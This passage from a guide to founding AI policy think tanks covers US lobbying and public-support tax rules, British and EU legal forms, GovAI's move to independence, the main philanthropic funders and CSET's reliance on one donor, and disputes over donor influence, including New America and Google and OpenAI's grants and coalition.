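At AVERI's planned cost per staff-year, $475,000 would pay for about one full-time lobbyist. Only a quarter of it, $118,750, can go on asking the public to press legislators, according to MultiState, a firm that helps organisations deal with state governments. If the charity spent $575,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25 per cent tax on the extra $100,000, or $25,000. It would risk its exemption only if it lobbied too much over a four-year period. The election covers the whole tax year no matter when in that year the charity files the form, so a centre that lobbies more than it planned can still elect in December.

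The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. Political Law Briefing (2026) gave the same ceiling in June. For a charity that spends $50 million, $1 million is only 2 per cent of its spending, less than the practitioners' rule of thumb would allow under the default test. Few new AI policy centres are close to that size. For smaller ones, the election is nearly always better because it allows more lobbying, sets a definite limit and does not count volunteers' time.

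### What counts as lobbying

Most of a think tank's work does not count toward the limit. *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations, defines what does. A message to a legislator or a legislator's staff is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public is grass-roots lobbying only if it does both and also encourages people to act, for instance by giving a senator's telephone number. Specific legislation includes proposals not yet introduced, so a centre that asks a senator to introduce its own draft bill is lobbying.

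The IRS does not count agency rules or court decisions as legislation, so a centre could press the Commerce Department for tighter export controls on AI chips all year without using any of its $475,000 lobbying allowance. But a treaty that will need the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative begins to negotiate it, so the ordinary work of a centre that wants an international agreement on AI could count as lobbying.

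The regulation illustrates its definitions with cases about pesticides, drugs and day care. Adapted to an AI policy centre, they come out like this:

| Activity | Is it lobbying? |
|---|---|
| Emailing a senator's staff to support a bill on AI audits | Yes, direct |
| Giving a legislator a paper on AI accidents that takes no view on any bill or proposal | No |
| Sending a committee testimony against a bill, without being asked | Yes, direct |
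| Giving a committee technical advice that it requested in writing | No |
| Sending an agency detailed draft rules to carry out a law that has already passed | No |
| Praising a bill in a public newsletter | No |
| Praising the bill and asking readers to write to Congress | Yes, grass-roots |
| Publishing a balanced study that concludes the bill should pass | No |

The exception for balanced studies is the most useful one to a think tank. The regulation calls them "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", but they can still recommend a particular bill if they set out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. A fact sheet that leaves out contrary evidence does not qualify. A study also does not qualify if the centre sends it only to people on one side of the argument, or if it tells readers to contact their legislators.

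The exception for technical advice applies only when a committee or another governmental body requests the advice in writing. A phone call from a staff member, as in Bertelli and Wenger's theory, would not qualify. An analyst who answers such a call with an opinion on a pending bill is lobbying, unless the answer is a balanced analysis.

Research can also become lobbying after the centre has finished it. Suppose a centre writes a report on a bill mainly for use in a campaign, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to write to Congress. Whatever it spent on the report in the six months before the mailing counts as grass-roots lobbying. If the centre also distributes the report widely without the letter, for example to universities and newspapers, before the campaign or at the same time, only the cost of the mailing counts.

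None of these exceptions lets a charity support or oppose a candidate for public office, however little it spends. Centres also have to check the federal disclosure law under which lobbyists register, which defines lobbying differently from tax law, according to Political Law Briefing. A call to a senior official about a draft regulation can count as lobbying under the disclosure law even though it doesn't count for tax.

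### When one donor pays for most of the work

Only a public charity can make the 501(h) election. A charity that gets too much of its money from too few donors fails the public support test and becomes a private foundation. Anything a private foundation spends on lobbying is taxable under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012). A centre that becomes a private foundation therefore loses its entire $475,000 lobbying allowance, though it can still publish balanced studies.

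Under the usual test, which the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes, at least one-third of income over five years must come from the public. Public Counsel (2025), a public-interest law firm in Los Angeles, explains that gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of the total. Grants from governments and publicly supported charities generally count in full.

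Suppose a centre received $10 million over five years, with $8 million from one private foundation and $100,000 from each of twenty other donors. The cap is 2 per cent of the total, or $200,000. The smaller gifts are each below the cap, so all $2 million of them count, but only $200,000 of the foundation's money does. Public support is therefore $2.2 million, or 22 per cent, and the centre fails the test. It would have passed if the foundation had given $4.3 million, because the other donors would have made up a larger share of the total.

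The centre can still fall back on the facts-and-circumstances test, under which the IRS lets a charity with at least 10 per cent public support argue that it is publicly supported. The charity has to show that it keeps trying to attract new support, and it helps if its board represents a broad range of interests and its work is open to the public. At 22 per cent, a centre that publishes everything and has a real fundraising programme would have a reasonable case. The accounting firm Baker Tilly advises charities not to rely on this test year after year and to raise their public support back above one-third.

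The direct remedy is more donors, and another seventeen gifts of $100,000 would bring this centre to just under 34 per cent. A grant from a publicly supported charity would raise the percentage faster, because the 2 per cent cap generally does not apply to it. A charity can sometimes also leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation, which is a large and unexpected gift from someone with no control over the charity. Without the foundation's $8 million, total support would be $2 million and the cap $40,000, so the twenty donors would count for $800,000, or 40 per cent. But a grant from a foundation that helped to start the centre and funds it every year will seldom qualify as unusual.

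The IRS gives a new charity its first five years to build up public support, so the public support test normally begins to matter in the sixth. A charity that passes the test in one year keeps its status through the next. A founder with a five-year pledge from one donor should start looking for other donors well before the pledge runs out.

### Britain and the European Union

England and Wales have no percentage limit on lobbying. A charity there must have only charitable purposes, such as advancing education, and changing the law cannot be one of them. It can campaign for a change in the law to serve its purpose, as long as campaigning does not become its only activity. An educational charity could press ministers for a law requiring AI companies to report serious accidents, but a body that existed solely to get that law passed could not be a charity. A charity may agree with a party's policy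 but may not support the party or its candidates. Before a general election, it must register with the Electoral Commission if it spends more than £10,000 on campaigning that could reasonably be seen as intended to influence votes.

These rules depend on the regulator's judgement, so a British charity has more freedom to campaign than an American one but less certainty about the limits. A founder who wants to campaign freely can set up an ordinary non-profit company limited by guarantee, but donations to it don't get tax relief, as with an American 501(c)(4).

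In the European Union, each country has its own legal forms. International groups in Brussels often use the AISBL, a Belgian non-profit association with an international purpose. It exists only once the government recognises it by royal decree, which can take several months. The ASBL, Belgium's domestic association, needs two founding members and exists as soon as they file its papers. Neither form has an American-style cap on lobbying, but a centre has to join the EU's Transparency Register and declare who funds it before it can meet European commissioners or their senior officials.

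### How the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has been through three of these arrangements. It began in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute, which later closed after a dispute with Oxford. In 2021 GovAI had to decide whether to stay at the university because its director, Allan Dafoe, was offered a senior job at Google's DeepMind. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. GovAI had already been considering becoming a non-profit, because it expected much less administration outside the university and more freedom to take on new activities. Most of its members also worked elsewhere by then.

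The departure took several months. Ben Garfinkel, who became acting director, wrote that managing these changes had been GovAI's main priority for the year. The staff reorganised the management, built a new website, raised $3.8 million and found a fiscal sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was part of a group of charities called Effective Ventures. The move gave GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and running programmes. GovAI stayed in the same building as its old host. It described the sponsorship as temporary, but the arrangement lasted until 2024.

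Leaving Oxford also removed a safeguard. The university's refusal had kept Dafoe from running an Oxford centre while working for an AI company. The new GovAI could make him its president, and he also joined its advisory board. A reader of the announcement asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of companies like DeepMind. GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation and that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from related decisions. It later published a conflict-of-interest policy. Withdrawing from decisions is a weaker protection than a ban on holding both jobs, because the choice of what to study can favour a company even if no one makes a decision about it.

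Leaving the sponsor was another large project. In its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), GovAI expected the process to take significant staff time and hoped that independence would make it easier to build a global presence. By the end of 2024, GovAI had an American 501(c)(3) with a British company limited by guarantee beneath it. Its advisory board had become a formal board of directors, and Dafoe had left the board. The operations team more than doubled, partly to take over the sponsor's work, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*. Contractors, including lawyers, accounted for 13 per cent of that year's $6.07 million budget, or about $790,000, though not all of that was for the move.

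| | 2023, under the sponsor | 2024, year of the move | 2025, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Full-time staff at year end | About 20 | 30 | 40 |

GovAI grew quickly after leaving its sponsor, but not only because it was independent. Governments' interest in AI had surged in 2023, and GovAI was about to receive a large new commitment from Open Philanthropy before the move was complete. Independence let GovAI choose its own office, and in 2025 it moved from Oxford to central London, closer to the officials it advises. It is harder to confirm that independence reduced administration, as hoped. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a first audit, a separate team for personnel matters and a new general counsel. Some of that comes with doubling in size, but a sponsor would have handled much of it.

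Independence also made the public support test more relevant to GovAI. In early 2024 GovAI expected Open Philanthropy's new commitment to cover most of its costs for the next two years, and it planned to hire a full-time fundraiser to find other donors. It wanted them for resilience, it said, but the test also gives an American charity that relies mainly on one foundation a legal reason to find others.

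One of GovAI's former hosts, the Future of Humanity Institute, has closed, and the other, Effective Ventures UK, expects to wind down in 2026 or later as its remaining projects become independent (*Trustees' Report*, 2025). If GovAI had stayed with either, it would eventually have had to leave on the host's timetable.

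## Raising philanthropic money

Much of the money for AI policy centres comes from a few donors, and one gives far more than the others. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than $200 million of it from other donors. Smith (2026) wrote in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it was on course to give $2 billion in 2026. These totals include global health and farm animal welfare, so only part of the money goes to AI policy.

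Coefficient's grants can still be very large for this field. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, received $36 million in November 2025. Berger told Smith that donors should fund expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators could later hire the experts. Coefficient also prefers neglected causes, including ones most people find strange. It spends less than it might on American democracy because many others already fund it.

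### The other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who co-founded Cambridge's centre on existential risk. It recommended about $34 million in grants in its 2025 round, most of it for AI. Several advisers estimate how much good each applicant would do with extra money, and software combines their estimates. One enthusiastic adviser can be enough to win a grant, which helps a centre with an unusual idea.

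Humanity AI is a group of ten American foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and democracy, education, jobs, culture and security. A civil-society centre that represents workers or artists has a better chance of getting this money than a think tank that studies how humans might lose control of AI.

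Founders Pledge, a charity to which entrepreneurs promise part of their future wealth, makes much smaller grants. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five, which add up to about $1.16 million:

- $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, to test how well AI models manipulate people, before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August.
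- $301,600 to Future Matters in Berlin, to help about 130 organisations coordinate their responses to events such as a major model release.
- $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work in defence of Britain's AI safety institutions.
- $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, for a public dashboard that makes test results comparable.

Halcyon Futures gets involved earlier than most donors. It looks for experienced people who might lead something new and helps them start. It was one of AVERI's first donors. The Hewlett Foundation, a large general foundation in California, has given CSET about $5.6 million, mostly for one programme on AI and cybersecurity.

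Founders can find more potential funders on the donor lists of similar centres. For example, the Sloan and Smith Richardson foundations appear in both the funding note in IFP's *Team* and CSET's *Funding Policy*.

### General support and project grants

A centre may spend a general support grant as it sees fit. A project grant pays for a named piece of work, usually with its own budget and a report at the end. Suppose a senator unexpectedly introduces a bill on AI audits. A centre with general support can move two analysts to the bill that afternoon. If project grants pay for all of the analysts' time, the director has to ask a funder for permission or find the hours elsewhere. Most of IFP's money is unrestricted, and IFP says this lets it act on opportunities as soon as they arise. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, told CSET's readers in 2021 that its funding let researchers choose the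 most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables.

General support also gives an American charity more room to lobby, because private foundations can't earmark grants for that.

Project grants often don't cover the full cost of the project. If rent, accounting and management add 30 per cent to a project with $200,000 in direct costs, the full cost is $260,000. A funder that allows only 15 per cent for overheads pays $230,000, and the centre must cover the other $30,000 from its general support. A centre with six such projects a year and no general support is $180,000 short each year.

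A think tank without secure funding can turn into a consulting firm, as Todd Moss of CGD saw happen to development institutes. A director with two months' money left might accept a three-month contract from a government agency. The contract pays for the analysts' work on it, but not for time to develop their own ideas or apply to a foundation. When it ends, the centre is no closer to a long grant and needs another contract. After a few years, clients are choosing nearly all of the centre's research questions.

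Funders still have good reasons to make project grants. They can check whether the centre did the work they paid for, and they can support one programme without supporting the rest. The Rockefeller Foundation could pay CSET to study the federal government's use of generative AI without taking a view on its research into the Chinese military. A project grant is also a cheap way for a new donor to try out a centre. Project grants also suit work with a deadline, such as the tests for the EU's AI Office, which Apart is running as a six-month task force. Keeping the team on for longer would require another grant.

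Hewlett's grants to CSET were restricted to its CyberAI programme, but CSET could decide how to spend the money within it. This kind of grant is the next best thing to ask for when donors won't give general support.

### CSET's dependence on one donor

Open Philanthropy gave CSET its first $55 million in 2019. Two more grants followed, one of $8 million in January 2021 (Good Ventures, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*) and one of $38.92 million over three years (Good Ventures, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*). The table also includes the grants listed in the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* and the Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University*.

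| Date | Donor | Sum | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Launching CSET |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2,000,000 | 2 years | CyberAI programme |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8,000,000 | No term listed | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38,920,000 | 3 years | General support |
| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $3,000,000 | 3 years | CyberAI programme |
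| November 2023 | Rockefeller Foundation | $250,000 | 15 months | Generative AI in the federal government |
| December 2023 | Hewlett Foundation | $300,000 | 2 years | CSET |
| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 | 1 year | CSET |
| **Total** | | **$107,745,000** | | |

Open Philanthropy gave $101.92 million of this, or 95 per cent. The true share is lower, because CSET has more than twenty other donors and publishes only a range for each one's giving. Six of them, including Hewlett, are listed as giving from $1 million to just under $10 million. Open Philanthropy's share was 89 per cent if every donor without a known total gave the least its range allows, and 62 per cent if they all gave the most. Both figures assume that the ranges show each donor's total giving to date.

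CSET had more than 50 full-time staff in 2021. If Open Philanthropy had left and nobody had replaced it, the remaining 11 to 38 per cent of income would have paid for 5 to 19 of those 50 people, and some of that money was tied to particular programmes. Georgetown could have kept the name and the office going, but it was not paying for the research. A centre like CSET would also lose some of the value of its past work, because a database of Chinese military contracts goes out of date when nobody is paid to maintain it.

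A large donor can also keep giving for longer than expected, as Open Philanthropy did after Jason Matheny left CSET. Hewlett's support for CSET averaged $1 million a year under the first two grants. It then fell, mainly because Hewlett had set up its cybersecurity programme for a limited time and was winding it down by 2023.

CSET expected the 2021 money to last through 2025. In the second half of 2025 it appointed Helen Toner as interim executive director, set up an advisory board and reviewed its strategy, according to its annual report, CSET (2026). It has also started selling memberships to companies, foundations and individuals, and the most expensive one includes three private briefings (CSET Forum). CSET may have taken these steps because its largest grants were running out, but a healthy centre might also take them in its seventh year.

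### The $40 billion projection

In September 2026 Berger told Smith that wealth from AI could add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, four or five times what the Gates Foundation gives. He used an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10 per cent of that each year, they would add $37 billion, or about 6 per cent, to the record $617.2 billion that Americans gave in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that the figure came from a model and that nobody had committed to it.

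Only Anthropic's listing has happened so far. The company joined the Nasdaq on 19 November at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The same article reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June (The Straits Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*, 2026). In August its finance chief told staff that it was aiming for 2027, or earlier if growth stayed strong (Kanchwala, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*).

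The amount that Anthropic's IPO could bring to charity is uncertain because it depends on the share price. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* that the company sold its shares at $83, and that they closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell 13 per cent on the second. Anthropic has set aside about 847 million shares for a new Public Benefit Fund, and the second day's fall cut their value by nearly $11 billion, more than the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient has directed since 2014.

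The rate at which donors will spend is at least as uncertain as the share price. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, Geneva Global, a consultancy that advises donors, expects AI donors to behave much like earlier ones and give away closer to the minimum than the maximum. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year. At that rate, the $37 billion would fall to $18.5 billion. Donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts that many Anthropic employees are likely to use, have no legal minimum.

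Policy centres will compete for this money with causes such as global health and animal welfare. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic's fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, so it is of little use to a 501(c)(4). The OpenAI Foundation is a likelier source for some centres because it already funds work on making society more resilient to AI. Olson valued its stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. Taking money so closely linked to an AI company has other drawbacks. A centre should not include any of it in the 2027 budget until a donor has signed an agreement.

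### Reserves and the length of pledges

*Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) cites a Center for Effective Philanthropy survey in which 69 per cent of non-profits reported losing public or private funding in 2025. A new centre should aim to hold six months' spending in reserve, and closer to a year's if one donor provides most of its income. Replacing a large donor often takes more than six months, and closing properly takes about three months, to deal with staff notice, the lease and the final accounts.

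Money for projects doesn't count as a reserve. A centre that costs $3 million a year spends $250,000 a month. If it has $1.5 million in the bank but must spend $1.1 million of that on named projects, the rest covers less than seven weeks of costs. Building a reserve out of income is slow. If $2 million of the centre's yearly income is general support and it saves a tenth of that, it needs seven and a half years to save six months' costs. Asking the first donor to include a reserve in the founding grant is much easier.

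A founding pledge should last at least three years, since a centre with a shorter one will have trouble hiring senior people. The director should ask for a decision on renewal a year before the money ends, while there is still time to find another funder. CSET received another grant in August 2021, more than two years before its original five-year grant was due to end. Foundations often make a smaller final grant when they stop funding an organisation, and a founder can ask for the first agreement to include one.

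A funder may be unable to keep its pledges. When Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, his foundation had promised money to many groups working on AI and pandemics. Some never received it, and others faced demands to return what they had been paid. The head of one animal-welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

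### Finding a second donor and refusing a grant

A centre should start looking for a second large donor in its first year, when it is new and interesting and doesn't yet need the money. A reasonable aim is for no donor to provide more than half of the budget by the end of the first pledge. The $3 million centre in the earlier example gets $2.4 million from one foundation. If a second donor gives $900,000 a year and the first reduces its grant to $1.5 million, the budget stays the same and the centre keeps at least half of it if either donor leaves. Some donors will hesitate because they expect the first foundation to pay for everything. The first donor can help by saying publicly how much of the budget it will cover.

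Two donors give a centre little protection if their money comes from the same place. Coefficient got about four-fifths of its 2025 money from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though the couple moved their stake into a non-profit last year, and Tallinn led the company's first large funding round. A centre supported by Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and three Anthropic employees has five donors, but a crash in AI shares could hurt all of them at once. An older foundation with a broad endowment, such as Hewlett or Sloan, would be a better next donor for such a centre than another AI investor, even if it gave less.

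A centre should refuse a grant that costs more to carry out than it pays, unless it has general support to spare and would have done the work anyway. It should also turn down a one-year grant that requires permanent hires, or a project that would take its best analyst away from its main subject just before a vote. A large gift can push a small American charity below the public support threshold, so the director should work out the charity's public support percentage before accepting. If a donor wants to approve the findings before publication, the centre should say no, even if it is very short of money.

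## Company money, donor influence and disclosure

Most donor influence is harder to see than a request to approve findings before publication. A director drops a subject that no funder likes, or an analyst softens a sentence about a company that helps fund the centre, and nobody outside the centre finds out. If this happens often enough, the centre is captured, meaning that its work bends towards the interests of those who fund or surround it. Governments can be captured too. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes 27 patterns of corporate capture, in which regulation and public bodies come to serve companies rather than people.

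### Four forms of influence and the evidence for each

| Form | How it works | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | The donor pays for some questions and leaves others without money | The centre changes its subjects after a grant, while similar centres without that donor keep theirs |
| Self-censorship | Staff avoid findings they expect the donor to dislike, though nobody has asked them to | Drafts that grow milder during internal review; silence about a donor's scandal that similar centres discuss; accounts from staff |
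| Selection | The donor funds, or the director hires, people who already agree | A comparison of the people chosen with equally qualified people turned down |
| Direct interference | The donor asks the centre to change a paper, withdraw it or dismiss its author | Emails, a contract with a veto, a paper that disappears |

A paper whose conclusions suit its donor is weak evidence of any of these forms of influence. The author may have held the same opinion for ten years, and the donor may have chosen the author for that reason. Such selection changes how many people with a given opinion can afford to work on a subject full time, without changing anyone's mind. It is the hardest form of influence to prove, because only the donor and the centre know who else applied. Direct interference leaves the best evidence, but a donor who has chosen well will seldom need to interfere.

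### New America and Google

The best-known dispute over a technology company's money took place at New America, a Washington think tank founded in 1999. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given the think tank more than $21 million, according to Kenneth Vogel's August 2017 New York Times article, *Google Critic Ousted From Think Tank Funded by the Tech Giant*. Schmidt had chaired New America's board until 2016. The think tank's Open Markets programme, led by the journalist Barry Lynn, studied monopolies and often criticised Google.

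On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn posted a short statement that praised the fine and urged American regulators to act too. Vogel reported that Schmidt told Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, that he was unhappy about the statement. It disappeared from the website and reappeared within hours. A few days later Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. She emailed him that the decision was "in no way based on the content of your work", but also accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole".

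Lynn blamed pressure from Google. Slaughter called that false and said Lynn had repeatedly refused to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality. Google said the statement had not led it to change its funding for 2017, and that Schmidt had never threatened to cut off funding.

The most telling evidence is an older email that Vogel also quoted. Before an Open Markets conference in 2016, Slaughter, New America's president, told Lynn that the organisation was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and asked him to think about how he was endangering funding for others. The email shows that she weighed a donor's reaction when she judged a colleague's work and passed the worry on to him, though it doesn't show that Google asked for anything. The two accounts of the departure also overlap more than either side admitted, because failing to warn colleagues before criticising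 a company is a serious breach of collegiality mainly when the company pays for their work.

After the programme's removal from New America, Lynn and about ten colleagues formed the Open Markets Institute, an independent non-profit that continued the campaign against monopolies. Lina Khan, who had worked with Lynn at New America, became head of the Federal Trade Commission in 2021.

### What OpenAI pays for

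OpenAI now funds think tanks openly. In August 2026 it announced grants to 14 projects, worth $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. More than 400 people and organisations had responded to its call, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects run for six months, and the grantees will report in 2027.

The recipients differ widely in their politics. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Urban Institute will jointly run a commission on AI and jobs. The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that follow workers from job to job, and the Tax Foundation will study how to raise revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits. The Abundance Institute will compare how American states can supply data centres with power. The Centre for European Policy Studies and the European Centre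 for International Political Economy will study who gains from AI and who owns it. The Windfall Trust will expand a network of working groups on economic policy.

Three more grants went to American security organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself without control, the Nuclear Threat Initiative will study how countries could share information about AI and biological risks, and the Council on Strategic Risks will train national security staff. The other four grants went to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Yonsei University in South Korea, and a mathematics institute and a public hospital in Brazil.

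The cash is about $71,000 a project. At AVERI's planned cost, that would pay for one person for eight weeks. AEI does not depend on a sum like that, so fear of losing it is unlikely to silence anyone there. OpenAI has more influence over which questions the projects study. Its application form, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), asked applicants to name the proposals from OpenAI's own April policy paper that they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". Critics could therefore apply, but they had to criticise ideas that OpenAI had chosen. Tech Policy Press called the April paper a "policymercial" and argued that it proposed concepts OpenAI had helped to defeat in California. None of the 14 projects is mainly about AI companies' legal liability, copyright practices or market power.

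The credits have a similar but smaller effect. They can't be used on a competitor's models, so a team that wants to compare models from several companies has to find cash to use the other companies' models.

Neither the form nor the announcement specifies who can approve or stop publication, so a grantee has to settle that in its own agreement. OpenAI did well on disclosure, naming every recipient and describing every project. The Progressive Policy Institute also reposted Semafor's *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026) on its website the same day.

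OpenAI's other grants have different terms. In a programme on teenagers' development, OpenAI (2026) requires a final report and may prefer research that involves ChatGPT or can inform regulators soon. According to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*, the OpenAI Foundation gave non-profits $40.5 million to spend however they chose, although it had asked them to apply with projects on subjects such as AI literacy. Unrestricted grants give a donor the least room to interfere after payment, but the donor still chooses who receives them.

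### The child-safety coalition

The San Francisco Standard reported that the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition had emailed child-safety groups across the country to ask them to endorse its policy proposals. Organisers told the Standard that the emails did not reveal that OpenAI had founded and funded the coalition. At least two groups withdrew when they found out. The report was about a campaign, not think tanks, but some 2026 coverage gave the impression that OpenAI had been secretly paying for non-profit research. One example is Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, which took the story from the Standard. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* also drew on the Standard.

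OpenAI's role was already on the public record. On 9 January, it had announced a ballot measure on children and AI jointly with the campaign group Common Sense Media (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI filed a *Statement of Members* (2026) with the state of California, giving the coalition's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But few people who receive an email about child safety will search a state register before replying. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published in June, OpenAI asks groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement). By the organisers' account, the coalition's emails did not meet that standard.

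### The case against the safety donors

Critics make a similar charge against the philanthropists who fund work on the dangers of AI. At its strongest, the charge is that a few rich people, some with investments or relatives in an AI company, fund so many of the people and groups in the debate that officials mistake one opinion for several.

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro (2023). The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, the places Politico named included RAND, CSET, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, which both help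 to write AI law.

Open Philanthropy was also funding those last two directly. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity to RAND, whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been the founding director of CSET. A committee member could therefore read a paper from one grantee, ask a fellow paid by a second grantee to assess it, and invite a witness from a third.

Some funders and their staff also have ties to the AI company Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. If a government requires expensive safety tests, a company that already runs such tests may lose less than its competitors.

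The same network also funds journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose donors include the Future of Life Institute, pays the salaries of reporters in other organisations' newsrooms. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell plans to spend that sum on coverage of AI by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, linked this funding to Anthropic. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the company back organisations that warn about the harms of AI. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive had himself given $1 million to a political fund that supports AI regulation.

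Fortune (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country. Some of President Trump's allies suspect that Humans First, a campaign aimed at his supporters, is astroturf because effective altruists had a part in its origins, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

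### The replies, and how far they go

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, answered that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. According to its website, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". When OpenAI criticised the fellowship, Crosson replied in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Horizon similarly says that it takes no side on legislation, that its donors do not choose the fellows, and that fellows work for the offices that host them.

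These replies are good answers to a charge of direct interference. Politico did not report any instruction from Open Philanthropy to a fellow, and a congressional office can ignore a fellow's advice or end the placement. Lazzaro called the influence covert, but Open Philanthropy published its grants on its website. As with OpenAI's coalition, the information was public, but people who needed it, such as a lobbyist or reporter dealing with a committee's staff, may not have seen it.

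Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy has given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars, yet both groups condemned Anthropic just before its share sale in November. This is a bigger problem for the claim that such groups serve the company, because a network that existed to protect its interests would have avoided that timing. Some of the other accusations are weaker still. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues against METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, partly on the ground that its chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether its tests are sound.

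Neither reply rules out a selection effect. A fellowship that seeks people who understand AI, and is funded by people worried about extreme risks, will probably attract applicants who share that worry, even if nobody asks about it. Horizon and Tarbell could test this by letting an outside researcher compare the earlier writings of the applicants they accepted with those of the strongest applicants they rejected. Until someone does this, critics have good reason to suspect that the donors have changed the mix of opinions in Washington, but they can't measure by how much.

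The donors' opponents also fund congressional staff. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Objections to Open Philanthropy's fellows apply to these fellows as well, since the companies have a more direct interest in the laws.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

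In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised its plan to become a for-profit company, asking who funded them. It did so as part of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of its founders, had brought to stop the change. The recipients included the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a three-person group that had worked on SB 53, California's law on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies.

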